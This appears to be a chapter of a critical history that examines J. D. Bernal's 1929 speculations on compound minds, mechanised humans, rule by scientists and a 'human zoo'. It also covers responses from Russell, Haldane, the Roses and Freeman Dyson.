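Bernal's best reason for the surgery is that it would let people connect their brains. If surgeons can join a nerve to an electrical apparatus, he reasons, they can also join it to another person's brain, by wire or radio. People would at first use these links to work on problems together. Later they would leave the links in place, until several brains functioned as a single organism, which he calls a compound mind. Each brain would keep some individuality, because it would have more connections within itself than with the others, but the brains would share their memories and feel each other's feelings directly. Some members would specialise in sensing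 things, and others in looking after the rest.

Bernal claims that such a mind could be immortal, barring accidents. Each brain would pass almost all its memories and feelings into the common stock before it died, and newer brains would replace the older ones "without losing the continuity of the self".

Saunders, writing for Ego Media, doubts that this would preserve a person. Someone's past thoughts might survive in other brains, but death would still end that person's thinking. He also asks why a multitude should preserve those thoughts better than a single recipient, except that the multitude keeps replacing its members. Finally, he asks how a brain could pick out one message when everyone else's were arriving at once. Bernal partly answers this last question, since his brains are mostly busy with their own development and communicate only for some common purpose. He says much less about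 whether the person survives. The self that continues is the group's, and the *Taranaki Daily News* reviewer had already complained in 1929 that he did not distinguish the brain from the personality. Bernal says only that each brain will feel itself part of the whole more completely than the most fanatical member of a sect, which might make death easier to accept but would not prevent it.

Bernal then replaces the brain as well. He writes that people will have a thousand materials from which to make life, where nature had only one. Manufactured living matter will first take over memory and reflexes. The brain will spread out into separate groups of cells, so that every part can be reached for repair, and synthetic parts will replace the original cells. He asserts that replacing a cell "would not destroy the continuity of consciousness". His proposal needs this to hold even for the last original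 cell, which is harder to believe than for a single replacement, and his only support is that the change might be very gradual. Eventually nothing of the original human material remains, except perhaps as a curiosity. His speculation ends with the suggestion that consciousness may come to exist in clouds of atoms that communicate by radiation, or turn entirely into light.

When Bernal later combines his first two fields, he finds that replacing the body makes much of his plan for living in space unnecessary. People without most of their bodies would need very little oxygen or food, so they would not need to live in enclosed globes. They would live as small clusters of minds in cold, empty space and work through instruments spread over immense distances. They would also experience time differently. A tennis player already treats the ball's next position as part of the present, and Bernal thinks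 a mechanised person's present might include years or centuries. The physical parts of the scheme are fairly consistent with each other, but he has much more trouble with the psychology.

### The missing machine

Bernal's machines can see, move and carry messages, but they depend on human brains to think. Saunders writes in Ego Media that even Bernal does not imagine that anything except a human brain might ever produce thoughts. This is right about machines built from scratch, but a little too strong for the end of Bernal's chapter on the flesh, where he arrives at a thinking machine by replacing the parts of a person until the mind is wholly synthetic.

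Stafford Hatfield had identified the "mechanical brain" as the missing invention a year earlier, in *Automaton*, but was gloomy about the prospects. Alembic Rare Books' *The Difficulty Would be Stupendous* quotes some of his verdicts. He thought the difficulty of getting a machine to read print and handwriting was probably "insuperable", and that if any technical problem was insoluble, typing from dictation was. He thought a light-sensitive relay could signal that something was approaching a crossroads, but that it would be "next door to impossible" for it to distinguish a man, a car, and a horse and cart. Hatfield had at least picked the right problems, since each requires a machine to recognise something. Cecil Chisholm was more excited in *Vulcan* (1927), another volume in the series, writing that the inventor of a punched-card calculator had come "very near to giving mankind a machine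 which can think".

Better evidence was available in the Vickers Predictor, a mechanical computer in service from 1928 that worked out where to aim an anti-aircraft gun at a moving aeroplane. According to Ego Media, nobody in the series mentions it. Saunders's explanation is that these writers pictured machines as artificial limbs and senses for a human brain, and thought in terms of mechanics when the missing part would be electronic. *The machine man of 1925*, a chapter of his *Imagined Futures*, treats the failure as an example of how habits of thought limit prediction. Calculating machines already existed, so Bernal could not have excused the omission by saying that his method left out unimagined discoveries. On Lyell's principle, he should have asked where those machines were leading.

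Haldane discussed the subject in "Machines that Think", an article for the *Daily Worker* in August 1940. He must have revised it later, because the version reprinted in *A Banned Broadcast* (Haldane, 1946) includes a joke about doodlebugs, the German flying bombs of 1944. He begins with the anti-aircraft predictor, which does in a fraction of a second a calculation that would take an expert minutes or even hours. He writes that such machines were doing work "which was supposed to be possible to the mind only". Other machines could solve twelve simultaneous equations, or find the factors of a 21-figure number in a few minutes.

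Despite its title, Haldane's article does not suggest that a machine might have ideas of its own. He concludes that mathematics will come to rely on instruments, as the other sciences do, and that children will probably have much less of it to learn by heart. In his 1968 foreword, Bernal mentions the electronic computer, alongside the laser, as a triumph of physics that was useful for guidance and communications, but he does not ask whether it might think.

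## Who would rule, and who would be left behind

Russell argues in *Icarus* that science will serve whoever holds power. In his last chapter, "Possibility", Bernal replies that scientists will come to hold power themselves, without seizing it. Scientific bodies begin as advisers and "will probably never become anything else", but he thinks that as psychology becomes more rational, advice will count for more and force for less, until the advisers effectively rule. He believes America, China and Russia have already begun to adapt to the idea.

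The scientists would then keep the world going as "an efficient food and comfort machine" and work out the secrets of nature for themselves. Everyone else would enjoy their bodies, practise the arts, patronise the religions and leave the machinery alone. Psychology and physiology would give the rulers the means to keep the public perfectly docile while it seemed perfectly free. In this way, Bernal writes, "the dreams of Dædalus and the doom of Icarus may both be fulfilled".

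Bernal therefore accepts most of what Russell feared, including the use of physiology to make people obedient, and objects only to the people Russell put in charge. If the present rulers imposed such a system, he argues, it would be "essentially unstable". The rulers would become less and less efficient, the intelligent people they had shut out would become better at opposing them, and a revolution would follow. But Russell's rulers could also inject the intelligent rebels or offer them jobs, and Bernal doesn't explain why scientists would refuse to help.

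Bernal also misses Russell's main warning, that scientists wrongly imagine people like themselves will control their reforms. Russell applied this to scientific administrators too. "Technical scientific knowledge does not make men sensible in their aims," he wrote, and he expected the people in charge of the injections to be as stupid and prejudiced as the officials of his own day. Bernal assumes that scientists will stay curious once they run the world, but if science became the way to power, it would presumably attract people who wanted power.

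Bernal concedes part of this. He writes that even a scientific state must keep increasing its power over its environment, or it will "relapse into pedantry and become a perfectly ordinary aristocracy". Space travel and surgery are therefore politically useful, because they keep the rulers from stagnating. In his chapter "The Devil", he worries about the same decay inside the laboratory. He compares the scientist of 1929 to a savage who hunts alone and will soon run out of game. Future research will need hundreds of people working to a plan for years, and they will lose some originality as a result. He wants to educate routine workers well enough to change the course of the research, and to have organisers turn the "incoherent ideas" of the thinkers into plans. He says pedantry and bureaucracy "can be made to vanish" once people understand how they arise, though Russell would probably have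 objected that the organisers were themselves bureaucrats.

### A Soviet state run by scientists

Bernal doubts that an ordinary capitalist state would let a scientific corporation become so rich and powerful. He thinks it "very probable" that the world will first have to pass through "complete proletarian dictatorship". In a future Soviet state, free from the danger of capitalist attack, the scientific institutions would then gradually become the government.

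Hilary and Steven Rose, in their essay on Bernal published by Verso, say that he had joined the Communist Party in the 1920s. If so, his Marxism was odd, because he expected the workers' victory to produce another ruling class, whereas Marx expected it to end class rule. In the same chapter he gives "rationalized capitalism or Soviet state planning" equal credit for progress towards feeding everyone. In 1929 he seems to have valued communism largely for its generous support of science. According to the Roses, he was arguing by 1931 that intellectuals must ally themselves with the working class. In his 1952 pamphlet *Marx and Science*, he wanted almost the reverse of what he had predicted in 1929, with most scientists coming from working families and working people joining in research on their own problems.

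Events in the Soviet Union later went against his prediction that scientists would become the government. Trofim Lysenko, a plant breeder, rejected conventional genetics as bourgeois science. In 1948, as the Roses recount, he defeated his opponents at a meeting of the Soviet academy of agricultural science by revealing that Stalin had ruled in his favour. Geneticists had to give in or face persecution. Nikolai Vavilov, the best known of them, had already died a prisoner in 1943. The government had decided a scientific question wrongly, and contrary to Bernal's argument about inefficient rulers, no revolution followed.

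Bernal defended Lysenko and, after Stalin died in 1953, praised him as "a great scientist". Haldane, who had also become a communist, supported Lysenko as far as he felt able, asked for fuller data, and eventually let his Party membership lapse. Bernal's condition for scientific rule lets any government put off a test of such rule for as long as it has enemies. He could have said that the condition had not been met in the Soviet Union because the country still faced capitalist enemies.

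### Whether desires can change

Bernal thought people could not conquer the world and the flesh until they had dealt with the devil in their own minds. This made his whole scheme depend on psychology, which he considered hardly more advanced than physics in Aristotle's time.

Russell had suggested in one of his *Sceptical Essays* (1928) that the scientific age was nearing its end. As Bernal reports the argument, people would turn from physics to metaphysics because the hope physics had offered was vain. In *The Twilight Of Science*, Russell observed that "the man in the laboratory has begun to lose his faith" just as the man in the street was acquiring it. Bernal agrees that hope may decide whether an age is creative, but he thinks hope has ordinary causes. He says every culture contains some "perverted individuals" of unusual ability and a mass of people who hold firmly to tradition, and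 the tradition decides which abilities count. A man who becomes a physicist now would have been a scholastic theologian in the Middle Ages. India made use of its ascetics and America of its salesmen. Since the ruling class will "pay the piper and call the tune", the future of science depends on who rules. Industry had given science so much power that science might itself become the ruling tradition.

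Freud had led Bernal to see intellectual work as compensation for unsatisfied primitive desires. Bernal worried that if psychologists learned to satisfy those desires, people might lose interest in science and settle down for ever to "an idyllic, Melanesian existence" of eating, dancing and making love. But he hoped that freedom from inner conflict would release more energy for thought than it took away.

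Freud divided the mind into the id, which holds primitive wishes, the ego, which deals with reality, and the super-ego, which holds a person's ideals. Bernal argues that rationalists had tried to put the super-ego in charge and failed, partly because its ideals were full of distorted primitive wishes. Others had followed the id and failed because its wishes were too infantile and contradictory to satisfy. He thinks psychologists would now use analysis or education to bring people's ideals into line with reality and make the id harmless. The result would be a life in which "a full adult sexuality would be balanced with objective activity". Bernal thinks such people would be almost bound to transform the universe and themselves, because they would never be content to sit and think in circles.

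Bernal doesn't show why they wouldn't be content to dance. His balanced adult also has little in common with the mechanised man in his earlier chapter, who gives up love-making along with his body.

Russell looked for a way to make people kinder and concluded that only people who were already kind would use it. Bernal has much the same difficulty, because somebody must decide which ideals agree with reality. In his scheme that would presumably be the scientists, whose desires need examining as much as anyone's.

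Haldane had expected outside pressure, especially the danger of war, to force people to adjust their morality. By *The Inequality of Man* (Haldane, 1932), he was closer to Bernal. He admits in one essay that he would get considerable satisfaction from hitting people in the face with a spanner, and that he very much enjoyed killing during the war. He says that if Freud hadn't encouraged him to notice such motives, he might have disguised them as moral indignation and preached a national or class war. He now thinks that war and revolution "will only be abolished from within". His hope is more modest than Bernal's, because he doesn't expect the wish to be violent to go away and only tries to work it off in other ways.

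### The ten per cent and the human zoo

Bernal knew that most people would find the bodily changes he proposed repulsive, and he had felt the same distaste himself. He argues that as such changes come faster, people find them harder to bear, but each one also strengthens the "mechanists" who bring them about and who have so far always overcome this hostility. A severe crisis in industrial civilisation could still defeat them. Bernal allows that Aldous Huxley, D. H. Lawrence and Russell, who had all written gloomily about mechanisation, might be right about where it was leading.

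Dimorphism, Bernal's term for humanity splitting into two kinds, would end the conflict without a winner. One kind would live a balanced human life in the old way, and the other would go "groping unsteadily beyond it".

In his final chapter, Bernal reaches the same idea by way of evolution. Human societies have existed mainly to feed people and keep them comfortable, and he believes they are close to succeeding. Some people may then make thinking the purpose of their lives, rather than a means of survival as it was for their ancestors. But evolution seldom transforms a whole population, and "more fish remain in the sea than ever came out of it". Earlier aristocracies never became separate species because they differed only superficially from other people, who overthrew or copied them, but surgery would create a real barrier. Bernal supposes that scientists, technicians and people who thought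 like them, perhaps ten per cent of the world's population, would go ahead without trying to change the rest. The majority, given "peace, plenty and freedom", might leave these useful fanatics alone until it was too late to stop them.

Bernal also gives good reasons why this may not happen. Scientists depend on other people for money and technical help, and their laboratories employ more and more routine workers. They also need first-class minds, and they have to recruit widely from an educated public because nobody can tell which babies will be geniuses. Above all, scientists are emotionally conservative. Apart from their work they are like everyone else, and nobody would be more shocked to hear that they were founding a new species. He remarks that they feel they are serving humanity whether they are inventing submarines or depth charges.

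Bernal expects these obstacles to weaken. Scientists will control large funds of their own, outsiders will be less able to judge what the experiments are for, and schools will teach everyone to put scientific values above moral and political ones. He admits that the scientists, whom he expects to govern, may themselves be carried along, because "their curiosity and its effects may be stronger than their humanity". Russell had made a similar point in *Icarus*, writing that science "is no substitute for virtue".

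Bernal writes that the scientists could be seen as leaving humanity behind, or "the humanity that counts" could be seen as changing and leaving behind those who were "too stupid or too stubborn". There might not be room for both groups. The better organised beings would then be "obliged in self-defense to reduce the numbers of the others" until the others no longer seriously inconvenienced them. Bernal doesn't say how they would do this. It is also unclear why such powerful beings would need to defend themselves against a docile public, and inconvenience is a very low threshold for self-defence.

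Bernal's "very convenient solution" is for the transformed people to live in space while the old mankind keeps the Earth. The Earth might become "a human zoo", so intelligently managed that its inhabitants would not know they were there for observation and experiment.

Bernal gives his general scheme, "or something like it", about an even chance of occurring. He offers no calculation, and "something like it" could cover many outcomes, so the figure is not very useful as an estimate. It does suggest that he meant the forecast seriously.

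Bernal writes that the zoo ought to please both sides, since the scientists would get their knowledge and the humanists their good life on Earth. He senses that it doesn't, and attributes this to a wish for the future to be mysterious. A simpler explanation is that people object to being experimented on. Bernal describes the transformed as more powerful and better organised than the rest, but never gives a standard by which they would be better. His calling the people who refused to change stupid is also inconsistent with his earlier statement in "The Devil" that each side must follow its own desires, "accepting that his opponent may be as right as himself".

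### Russell and Haldane return to the subject

In *The Scientific Outlook* (1931), Russell also predicted government by experts. His view had moved closer to Bernal's, whether or not he had read him. He argued that experts were bound to gain power under socialism as well as capitalism, because ordinary voters could not judge questions such as currency and credit. He expected the winners of the next world war to grow lazy and let the experts take over. Although Russell grants these rulers excellent purposes and honourable conduct, making them much better men than the officials in *Icarus*, they create a worse society.

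Russell's rulers teach the workers' children to be "docile, industrious, punctual, thoughtless, and contented", and train their own to command. They also guard against the clever outsiders who, Bernal argues, would bring an oligarchy down. They admit an unusually able worker's child if he abandons his old friends, and reluctantly send him to "the lethal chamber" if he refuses. About 25 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men become parents, and the state sterilises the rest. It breeds governors for intellect and character and workers for patience and muscle, until they are "almost different species". The result is very like Bernal's dimorphism, but it comes from selective breeding and no one leaves the Earth.

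Russell's scientific state decays much as Bernal had feared. Elderly heads of research punish any discovery that upsets the official view, and progress slows. The governors, who are forbidden love and close friendship, become cruel and find an outlet in painful experiments on human beings. Russell thinks the system must end in bloodshed or "the rediscovery of joy", then adds that drugs might keep it going. He is clearer here than in *Icarus* that progress needs wisdom as well as science. He defines wisdom as "a right conception of the ends of life", and his experts have no room for art or private affection. In a preface to the 1949 edition, he wrote that these chapters might now seem more familiar because Huxley's *Brave New World* and James Burnham's *The Managerial Revolution* had popularised similar ideas.

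Haldane reviewed Russell's book and found its forecast plausible. He thought communism was already turning into government by technicians, and that this explained its success. But he complained that Russell, as a mathematician, understood symbols better than laboratories. Haldane saw no sign that researchers in the two laboratories he directed had lost faith. He wrote that Russell's state was one "of engineers rather than of biologists". He expected psychology to make people so much more self-aware that no ruling class could remain complacent.

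Russell had written that people must give up their love of the world to master it as technicians. Haldane replied that he had not appreciated the beauty of flowers until he began to breed plants. When he changed the chemistry of his own blood, he also wanted to know how it felt. After a record dose of calcium chloride, he dreamt that Edward Lear had written and illustrated a life of Christ. The answer is charming but shows only that Haldane enjoyed his work. Haldane was a biochemist, and the torturers in Russell's book are "surgeons, biochemists, and experimental psychologists".

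### Bernal's second thoughts, a critic and a defender

In his 1968 foreword, Bernal still considered the section on the devil the most important in the book, though he now found it too Freudian. He wrote that the final chapters, which include the split and the zoo, needed the most alteration, but he did not say what he would change. He hoped that studies of animal behaviour would help to predict the future of mankind.

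The Roses are sympathetic to Bernal's politics but critical of his faith in exceptional people, which he shared with Shaw and Wells. Their essay for Verso objects that he saw people evolving into "nothing other than disembodied intelligences". They note that where Bernal hoped scientists would lead social change, later radicals saw a profession divided between elite managers and insecure research workers. This is a strong objection to his ten per cent, who would need a common purpose to rule or to leave. The Roses are less reliable on the tone of the 1929 book, which they describe as straightforwardly optimistic. They think Bernal was always certain scientists would embrace his vision, but in "Possibility" he expects the idea of a new species to shock them.

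The physicist Freeman Dyson defended the book in May 1972, when he gave the third Bernal Lecture at Birkbeck College in London, saying that "astonishingly little of it has proved to be wrong". He said that people in 1929 had disliked technology because of gas warfare, just as people in 1972 disliked it because of Hiroshima and Vietnam. In his view, what people had learned since 1929 about its harmful effects changed only the details of Bernal's case. He credited Bernal with seeing that humanity could divide without intolerable strife if it spread out into space. But he left out the parts that most need a defence, the zoo and the reduction in the number of unchanged humans.

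Dyson disagreed with Bernal about the devil. He said Bernal had admitted that the chapter was the least satisfactory in the book, which is not quite what the foreword says. Bernal had relied on socialist organisation and applied psychology, but Dyson preferred the courage, common sense and good humour of the Pilgrims who settled Plymouth in 1620, and wanted to preserve such qualities unchanged. He also reversed Bernal's geography, with large bureaucracies running the region near the sun and small communities living as they pleased on distant comets, among trees designed by biologists to grow there. Michael McNeil, who later posted the lecture online, prefaced it with a passage from Dyson's *Disturbing the Universe* (1979), which imagines a million human species spread through the galaxy. Dyson wrote that there is "safety in numbers" even though some of these species would go mad and rule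 crazy empires.
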